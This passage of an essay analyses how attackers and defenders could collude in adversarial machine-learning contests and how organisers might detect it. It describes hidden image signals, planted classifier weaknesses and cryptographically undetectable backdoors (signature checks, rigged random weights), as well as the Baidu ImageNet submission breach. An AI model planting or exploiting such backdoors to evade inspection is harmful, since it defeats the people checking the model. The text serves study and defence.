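Colluders could also have exploited the timetable. AIcrowd told entrants that the top five would stay fixed for two weeks at a time, but Brendel and colleagues report only two such updates in a contest that ran from 18 July to 1 November. A defence with a hidden weakness could have earned its place on its merits, and an accomplice could then have submitted an attack that exploited the weakness. Until the next update, the attack would have scored well against that defence, and the defence would have kept its place. This could have been worth money,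 because the 20 leading teams in each track on 28 September were due to receive $250 each in computing credits. It would have been much riskier in the final evaluation, where the organisers ran all the entries against each other again.

The contest's rules against memory and randomness in defences would not have stopped these favours, because a defence can respond to a signal in the image without either. AIcrowd's list of rules also doesn't mention cooperation between teams. Entrants had to publish their code to qualify for the final scoring, so other people might have found a crude signal detector, but only after the submissions were in.

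To prevent cheating, Brendel and colleagues planned to let each attack communicate only with the defence it was facing, through a very limited interface. Colluding partners could still have used that connection. For every image it had to alter, an attack could send the defence 1,000 images of its own choosing, and the defence returned one of 200 labels for each, which can carry up to 7.6 bits. A colluding defence could therefore have used its labels to send the attack up to about 7,600 bits of information per altered image on how to fool that defence.

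After the contest, the organisers tested the three winning defences against attacks that no contestant had supplied, including four with full access to the models. The defences again did better than the baseline models, but only slightly. Colluders cannot influence a test like this, but this one came too late to affect the ranking.

### Finalists from each side

*Designing an attack-defense game* (Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament on bank data with a larger group of finalists. The defences are models that use a customer's card transactions to predict whether the customer will fail to repay a loan. An attack may change up to ten transactions per customer.

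The organisers supplied the opposition in the qualifying phase. The 58 attackers worked against one known model, and the 42 defenders against one standard attack, so friends on the other side could not help a team qualify. The ten best attackers and the ten best defenders then met in the tournament with two entries each, producing a 20-by-20 score matrix. Attackers no longer had access to the models, and average scores decided the ranking.

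The organisers measured a model's accuracy by its ROC AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a customer who defaulted than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a good model for this task scores about 0.7. An attack's score was how much it lowered the ROC AUC. The average reduction in the tournament was about 0.05, so one very large reduction would have noticeably raised an attack's average. Suppose a defence recognises a friend's altered transactions and reverses its predictions for those customers. Its ROC AUC falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and this reduction of 0.4 instead of 0.05 raises the attack's average over 20 defences from 0.05 to 0.0675. If the same team's other defence does this too, the average rises to 0.085.

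The defender would have lost less than the attacker gained. A defence's score for each pairing was the harmonic mean of its accuracy on clean and on attacked data, an average that is pulled towards the lower figure. The collapse would have reduced that score from about 0.67 to 0.42 in one of 20 pairings, lowering the defender's average across all 20 by 0.013.

Each colluding entry had less influence in the tournament than in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, because it made up a twentieth of the opposition instead of a fifth. But the tournament lacked the Challenge's main protection. A defence could fail completely against one attack and remain in the tournament, because its place was already safe and its other 19 results still counted in the average.

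Some of the strongest participants entered both tracks. Zaytsev and colleagues called the scores for an attack against a defence by the same author unfair, and left those squares blank in their chart of the results. It is unclear whether the official ranking also excluded these scores. Even if it did, two separate teams could still have made a deal, as they could in the SaTML contest.

### Published defences and money at stake

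*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 contest proposal, replaced rankings with prizes for specific achievements. Defenders would submit a program that labelled each picture as a bird or a bicycle, or declined to answer. A single confident mistake on a picture that human judges found unambiguous would break the defence. The organisers would publish each program with its training code and weights.

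Brown and colleagues planned to offer rewards for breaking certain defences, which they called "staked". Half of the prize money would go to the first staked defence to survive 90 days, and the other half would pay for the rewards. If several teams broke a defence in the same week, they would share its reward. Every few weeks, a review board would choose promising defences to stake and put up the money for them. A team could also stake its own defence by putting up the reward itself, and would get the money back if nobody broke it.

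**Planting a weakness.** A defender could train a classifier to mislabel any bird picture containing a secret pattern, and tell a friend about the pattern. The response to it could stay hidden even in published weights. The friend would then submit a suitable picture and collect the reward. Let R be the reward and k the number of teams that break the defence that week, including the friend. The pair's combined gain is

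R/k if the review board pays for the stake,

R/k − R if the defender pays for it.

The pair makes a profit if the board puts up the money. It gives up the defender's chance of the main prize, but that chance may be tiny because, according to the proposal, all known machine-learning systems make confident and blatant errors under attack. If the defender puts up the money, the pair can at best break even, and it loses if another team shares the reward or claims it first. Making defenders put up their own money therefore removes the profit from a planted weakness, but it also keeps out honest teams that cannot afford the risk.

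Other parts of the proposal would have limited the profit even when the board paid. The board would stake only defences it believed had some chance of surviving, so the classifier would have to be good apart from its secret. Each new defence would also have to withstand every previously submitted adversarial picture, so the pair would need a new pattern each time.

A defender who has worked on a classifier for months may know of a genuine weakness that others would take weeks to find, and could tell an attacker about it instead of planting one.

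The prizes also created an opportunity to collude in the other direction, probably a more valuable one, in which the defender pays an attacker not to report a mistake. An attacker who finds a mistake can claim a small reward, but the defender stands to win half of all the prize money. Suppose, with invented figures, that the main prize is $50,000 and the reward is $1,000. An attacker finds a mistake on day 80 and thinks there is an even chance that nobody else will find it in the remaining ten days. If the attacker says nothing, the defender can expect to win $25,000 on average. They can split that, and both do far better than if the attacker had reported the mistake.

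Staking one's own defence makes this worse, because the defender also gets the stake back if the attacker stays silent. The organisers planned to recheck all submitted attacks before awarding the main prize, but a recheck cannot find an attack that nobody submitted. The main protection is that any number of other attackers may find a mistake in a published classifier, and the defender would have to pay off each of them. Increasing the reward over the 90 days would also help, because staying silent would cost the attacker more.

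Brown and colleagues expected loopholes, so they asked readers to report any way for attackers or defenders to win prizes without following the spirit of the contest. They also gave the review board the power to withhold prizes in exceptional circumstances, such as cheating. The board could then have acted against a scheme that the written rules did not cover, if it learned of it.

The two-sided contest appears never to have run. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* said it would begin once researchers had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks of a warm-up round. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that got every picture right in all the warm-up tests, which let it decline to answer on a fifth of the pictures. The project page of Brown and colleagues says the organisers were checking this result and preparing to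 launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, which has a copy of that statement, dates it to April 2020 and the last change to the project's code to 17 September 2020. Good First Issue's *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, a listing updated in December 2025, gives the same date for the last change. No results from a two-sided phase are known, so nobody has tested the proposed prizes on real contestants.

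### Defences chosen by the organisers

Organisers can prevent deals between attackers and defenders by admitting contestants on only one side. *Adversarial Attacks on ML Defense Models Competition* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack contest held with a workshop at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The TSAIL group at Tsinghua University, which had won all three tracks in 2017, organised it with the security group of the Chinese company Alibaba.

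More than 1,600 teams first attacked 15 existing defences, and the best 100 then attacked a secret set of 15 others. The best 20 of those reached the final, which used the secret defences again with many more images. An attack's score was its average success rate over the defences, as in the non-targeted track of 2017. The attack programs could compute gradients from the secret models while they ran, but the teams could not study those models beforehand. The organisers wanted general methods, so they kept the models secret to prevent teams from fitting an attack to the details of one model.

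No defence in this contest had an owner competing for a rank, so nobody had a reason to sacrifice one. The remaining risk was that someone would leak information about the secret models. The winner scored 51.104 and the runner-up 50.961. The runner-up could have closed that gap by fooling one of the 15 models on about 2.1% more of its images. Seven of the secret models came from papers led by two of the organisers, Tianyu Pang and Yinpeng Dong, so a few people in one research group knew a lot about the targets. Nothing suggests that any of them, or anyone else, leaked it.

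The winning method also worked well outside the contest, which it would not have done if it had owed its rank to cooperative defences. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, tested a further developed version on nearly 50 defences. This version first learns which starting directions work best against the model it is attacking, and it gives up early on images that look too hard to alter. It found more errors than earlier methods in every case, with about a tenth of the computing steps on average.

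The design narrowed the contest. Dong and colleagues used only defences trained on adversarial examples, because these were the strongest known, gave consistent answers and had usable gradients. Contestants therefore never faced defences that hid their gradients, relied on randomness or had been invented to counter their attacks. The third-placed team noticed how similar the targets were. An ordinary attack easily fooled a typical model on about half the images, and about 40% were almost impossible to alter successfully. The teams were competing over the remaining 10%, which took many steps to attack successfully, and the rules allowed an average of only 100 gradient calculations per image. The top six teams finished within 0.22 points of one another.

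Rival defenders would have had a reason to find new ways to stop those attacks. Without these defenders, the contest could show which attack worked best on known defences, but not whether a new defence would withstand people trying to break it.

It is worse for the organisers to supply the attacks than the defences, because defenders can fit their entries to known attacks, as the noise defence in the bird-and-bicycle warm-up showed. Keeping the attacks secret would make this harder, but the result would still depend on how good the organisers' attacks were.

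After the CVPR contest, Dong and colleagues set up a public benchmark with some standard attacks and the five best from the competition. Users can submit both attacks and defences, so one person can again submit a matching pair.

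## How can organisers detect collusion, and what can they not detect?

Every scoring design that let outside teams enter on both sides left some profitable way to collude, so organisers who want to rule out collusion also have to look for it. They can examine the submitted programs, the altered images and the score matrix. These checks would expose a careless pair of colluders, but they would also make some honest teams look suspicious, and a careful pair could pass them all.

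### Reading the programs

A defence that scans each image for a partner's signal contains code with no honest purpose, and someone reading the code may notice it. Brown and colleagues planned to make this easier by accepting only readable code written for a few common machine-learning tools. In the *Build It, Break It, Fix It* secure-programming contests, breaking teams read builders' code and could accuse a builder of deliberately obscuring it. The organisers judged accusations by hand, though nobody made one in spring 2015.

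Those organisers also used automated tools to find building teams that shared code, and disqualified any they caught. A similar comparison could expose a leaked model in an image contest. The 2017 attack programs processed secret images and had no outside connection, so a program that computed its attack against a partner's private classifier during the contest had to include a copy of that classifier. Organisers could search each attack for model files that also appear in another team's defence, excluding the public models that many teams used. Colluders could avoid a match by training a substitute that imitates the leaked model.

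Brendel and colleagues planned to test whether classifiers obeyed their rule against memory, in order to catch models that memorised the original photographs and recognised them after an attack. The same test would catch a defence that identified its partner from the order of the images.

Reading the code helps little if the response to the signal is in the network's weights, because no one can interpret millions of numbers by eye.

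### Odd cells in the score matrix

A defence that deliberately fails when a colluding attacker signals it will have an unusually low score against that attacker in the score matrix. The table below uses invented figures to show the percentage of images each defence labelled correctly.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Attack D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 75 |
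| Defence 2 | 84 | 76 | 62 | 54 | 69 |
| Defence 3 | 82 | 70 | 10 | 50 | 53 |
| Defence 4 | 72 | 66 | 54 | 44 | 59 |
| Average | 82 | 73 | 49 | 52 | 64 |

If strong defences were simply better against everything, and strong attacks worse for everyone, each cell would be close to

row average + column average − overall average.

For defence 3 against attack C, the prediction is 53 + 49 − 64 = 38. The actual figure is 10, which is 28 points lower, while every other cell is within 11 points of its prediction. The true gap is larger, because the low cell has pulled down both of the averages used to predict it. A prediction based only on the other 15 cells is about 60. The same comparison would reveal an attack that spares a friend's defence, because that cell would be higher than predicted.

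Organisers can also leave out each opponent in turn and see whether the ranking holds. Attack C wins with an average error rate of 51%, ahead of attack D with 48%. Without defence 3, attack C drops to 38% and attack D leads with 47%. Attack C stays first if any other defence is left out, so its win depends on defence 3 alone. Organisers only need to recalculate the averages for this check, without rerunning the programs.

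Both checks work less well when colluders cheat only slightly or when there are many of them. In the targeted track of 2017, FatFingers finished 391 points behind second place. A colluding defence could have closed that gap by responding to a signal on about 8% of its images. This would hardly have shown in a table where the leading defences scored 60 points or more below their averages against some attacks. If several defences help the same attack, removing one leaves the others in place. Organisers could remove pairs instead, but 105 defences make 5,460 pairs, and removing some of them will change a close ranking even if nobody cheated. Even dropping a single defence would have moved FatFingers ahead of its second-placed rival if the rival had fooled that defence on over 391 more images than FatFingers had.

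### Honest entries that look suspicious

An unusually low score in one cell of the results table can wrongly suggest collusion. The sample defence that Kurakin and colleagues supplied in 2017 classified almost nothing correctly under one attack, although nobody had anything to gain from making this public classifier fail. A likely reason is that attackers could download the same classifier and compute their alterations on it directly.

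The contestant toshi-k writes in *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack* that their defence was based on a classifier that TSAIL had also used to compute its winning attack. Two such entries can fit each other closely simply because the contestants downloaded the same file.

Organisers can test for this by running the suspicious attack on a plain copy of the public model. If the copy also fails, the shared model probably explains the failure. If the copy resists the attack but the contestant's version fails, the organisers have a better reason to ask questions, although an honest change to the model may have introduced the weakness. A cell can also be too high for innocent reasons, such as a defender having trained on images from an attack whose method was public.

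With 145 attacks and 105 defences, the 2017 matrix had at least 15,225 cells. A test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would have flagged about 15 of them even if nobody had colluded. Organisers can use an odd result to decide where to look, but it would be a poor basis for a disqualification. A small contest would produce fewer false alarms, but also fewer results from which to estimate what is normal.

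### Running the entries again

Organisers can reimplement a suspicious attack from the team's description of its method. If the defence resists the reimplementation but fails against the submitted attack, the cause may be something in the submitted images that the described method would not produce. But the reimplementation may simply be weaker, because contestants spend months tuning their attacks.

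Attacks written by the organisers are more useful when an attacker is helping a defence. They contain no signal to that defence, so its accuracy falls to what it can achieve without help. Defenders may still tune their entries to the attacks they expect, as in the bird-and-bicycle warm-up.

A third option is to alter the attack's images, by amounts too small to see, before the defence receives them. Suppose colluders hide a 40-part signal by making each of 40 colour values odd or even. If the organisers randomly add 0 or 1 to each value, each part survives with probability 1/2, and the whole signal with probability 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

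Colluders who expected the organisers to alter the images could make larger changes and repeat their signal. A photograph in the 2017 contest had room for about 6,700 copies of each part of the signal. Even if the alteration garbled 40% of them, some 4,000 would remain intact, and a majority vote among the copies would almost never be wrong. The organisers would therefore do better to choose the alteration after entries close and keep it secret.

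The alteration can also hurt honest attackers. Kurakin and colleagues note that an attack designed to find the smallest possible change can fail when someone degrades the image, for example by rounding its pixel values. If organisers altered every image before scoring, they would be adding their own defence to every entry. They could instead base the official scores on the original images and run the altered ones as a separate test. If a defence's accuracy rose from 10% to 60% against one attack but barely moved against the others, either a signal or a fragile attack would be a plausible cause. A fragile attack would be especially plausible in a contest like the 2018 one, which rewarded the smallest changes.

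### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Cryptographers have shown that someone can plant weaknesses in a classifier that no practical inspection would find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get the decision it wants on any application by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

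In a contest, the defender would take the company's role, and the organisers would take the bank's. The defender would give the key to an attacker.

"Undetectable" here means that no efficient program can tell a backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient program finishes in a feasible time, which rules out trying every possible key. "Black-box" and "white-box" describe what the inspector can see. A white-box guarantee is much stronger because it holds even if the inspector has both the weights and the training data.

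A cheater can build a backdoor into a classifier using a digital signature scheme, which has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The cheater adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier, treating one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives whatever answer the cheater chose. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even with access to the code. This works for any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

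A person reading the code could still see the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Organisers could reject the entry for containing the check, even without knowing how to trigger it. Testing alone would not reveal the check unless the organisers had images from the partner's attack.

**A backdoor hidden in random weights.** The second construction has no suspicious code. It uses a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The network multiplies an input x by each row gᵢ of these numbers, adds a random shift bᵢ, takes a cosine, and adds up the results with trained weights wᵢ:

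label = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

A cheater follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data but draws the random numbers so that multiplying any row by a secret vector k gives a result very close to a whole number plus one half. The numbers still look like ordinary random numbers. Because cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding k to any input reverses the sign of every cosine in the sum, which reverses the label.

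Goldwasser and colleagues prove that finding the pattern in the weights is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but reliably spotting the backdoor would be a major breakthrough in code-breaking. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the core of this construction with ordinary scientific software and found no difference from clean models in their statistical tests.

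### What the proof means for a contest

Organisers cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting a classifier, because even a complete examination of its weights and training data could miss one of the second kind. Claims of robustness are also hard to verify. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a classifier could be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one even though someone with the backdoor key could fool it on every input.

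But contest organisers, unlike the bank, have the partner's altered images and can see the defence fail on them. With the random-weights backdoor, they could subtract an original photograph from its altered version and recover k, if the attack had added nothing else. They could then add k to other photographs and see the labels change. This would be strong evidence, though not proof, because some ordinary alterations also fool a classifier on many images. The signature backdoor cannot be exposed this way, because nobody can learn to sign a new image from signed ones, however many they see. In 2022 it was an open question whether a backdoor in a naturally trained model could have this protection and also be undetectable in the weights.

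The white-box proof also covers few of the classifiers entered in contests. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it applies only to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The leading 2017 defences were deep networks, many of them built on public models.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to much more general models, but assumes that honest developers also obfuscate theirs, meaning they scramble the program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. A contest that rejects obfuscated entries would exclude backdoors hidden this way. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also extend the result in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, hiding a backdoor in certain deep networks so well that even unlimited computing power would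 hardly help an inspector find it. But their backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, whereas most attack contests reward small changes to an input that alter its label.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out a weakness in the 2022 random-weights construction. Someone who has the weights but not the key can efficiently find more powerful adversarial examples than the key provides. The key would therefore give a colluding attacker no advantage over a capable rival if a contest published every defence, though it would still be valuable if the defences were kept secret.

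### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Organisers could instead try to disable any backdoor, for example by retraining the classifier from the team's code with their own random numbers. This would remove the random-weights backdoor, which depends entirely on rigged random numbers. If the retrained classifier resisted the partner's images, the organisers would have good evidence against the original. But retraining takes a lot of computing time, and it would not remove a backdoor that came from tampered training data.

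Training the finished network for a few extra rounds would take less compute, but a cheater can prepare for this. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it gives the same answers but the usual training method no longer changes its weights.

They also analyse smoothing, which averages the classifier's answers over many slightly noisy copies of an input. This removes the effect of any alteration that is small compared with the noise. Organisers normally don't know how large a backdoor's trigger may be, but in a contest with a fixed epsilon, epsilon limits its size. However, noise strong enough to cover epsilon would also make honest attacks less effective and the classifier less accurate. Weaker noise might leave the backdoor working, because a cheater can use an error-correcting code to make the trigger survive it.

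*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The paper illustrates this with a program that adds numbers, with sums wrapping round at some limit as on a clock face, and gets a random 15% of them wrong. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers, so that u cancels out. Because the inputs are randomised, each attempt fails less than half the time, so repeating it with new values of u and taking the most common answer gives the right sum almost every time. A cheater who had made the program fail on one particular sum would gain nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

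The method depends on the correct answers having a known structure, as they do in addition. The 2024 paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other mathematical functions. No such structure is known for deciding whether a photograph shows a panda. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach might one day work for practical models.

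Any such method also has limits. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that, with limited computing power, defence against backdoors with randomly chosen triggers is impossible for classes of models rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

A cleaned classifier is not quite the one the team entered, so its score may not describe the original. Cleaning is therefore more useful for checking a suspicious result than for producing the official score.

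### Private contact and the public record

None of these methods can detect a conversation. A defender can tell a friend which kind of alteration works best, or an attacker can agree to withhold an attack that would lower a friend's score, and the resulting programs contain nothing unusual. Organisers might see the messages if someone handed them over, but they can't reconstruct them from weights, images or scores.

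Organisers can look at who the contestants are. Brown and colleagues planned to accept up to ten attacks a day from any team whose email address was linked to a published paper, and to have newcomers write to the review board first. This would make it harder to invent contestants. They also expected board members to stand aside from judging recent co-authors, close colleagues, or their own supervisors and students. Organisers could check for the same connections between an attacker and a defender whose shared cell looks odd, although in a small research field many honest rivals have worked together.

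No organiser is known to have disqualified anyone for collusion between an attacker and a defender in an adversarial machine-learning contest. This is only weak evidence that such collusion has never happened, because many possible deals would leave no trace. When Slany and Kienreich secretly entered helper programs in the prisoner's dilemma tournament under an invented name, the public learned of it because they described it themselves.

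### How ImageNet caught a team from Baidu

The organisers of the ImageNet challenge, which ranked programs by how accurately they classified photographs, detected and punished a different breach. Researchers could send a program's answers at most twice a week to a test server that scored them against secret labels. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had used multiple accounts to get round the limit.

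The group was from the Chinese internet company Baidu. In a second notice on 2 June, ImageNet reported that the team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48. The team made more than 40 submissions during five days in March.

Extra submissions let the team try many nearly identical programs and report the one that happened to score best. They also let it decide what to work on next from its results on the test images, which were supposed to play no part in development. The organisers called the first advantage small but potentially significant. Small advantages mattered because the leading results were close. AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015) gives Baidu's error rate in May as 4.58%, against 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft in February.

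The irregularities had been going on for more than five months when the organisers noticed them on 14 May, three days after Baidu reported its new result. They contacted the team on 17 May. On 22 May they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results and asked it not to submit anything for 12 months, which press reports called a ban.

The team apologised for exceeding the limit. Baidu investigated, concluded that a team leader, Ren Wu, had told junior engineers to make the extra submissions, and dismissed him. Wu denied cheating. He argued, in remarks quoted by AIwire, that "you" in the rule meant each person, so a team of five could make ten submissions a week and about 260 over the project. He admitted that the team had twice exceeded ten a week, and called that a mistake.

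The organisers could prove this breach because the server had recorded every submission and the rule set a numerical limit. Even so, the wording left it arguable whether the limit applied to a person or a team. A secret signal or a private tip produces no such count. When Brown and colleagues planned their own contest three years later, they reserved the right to run extra tests for defences fitted too closely to the contest's private images, and cited press coverage of the Baidu case in that passage.
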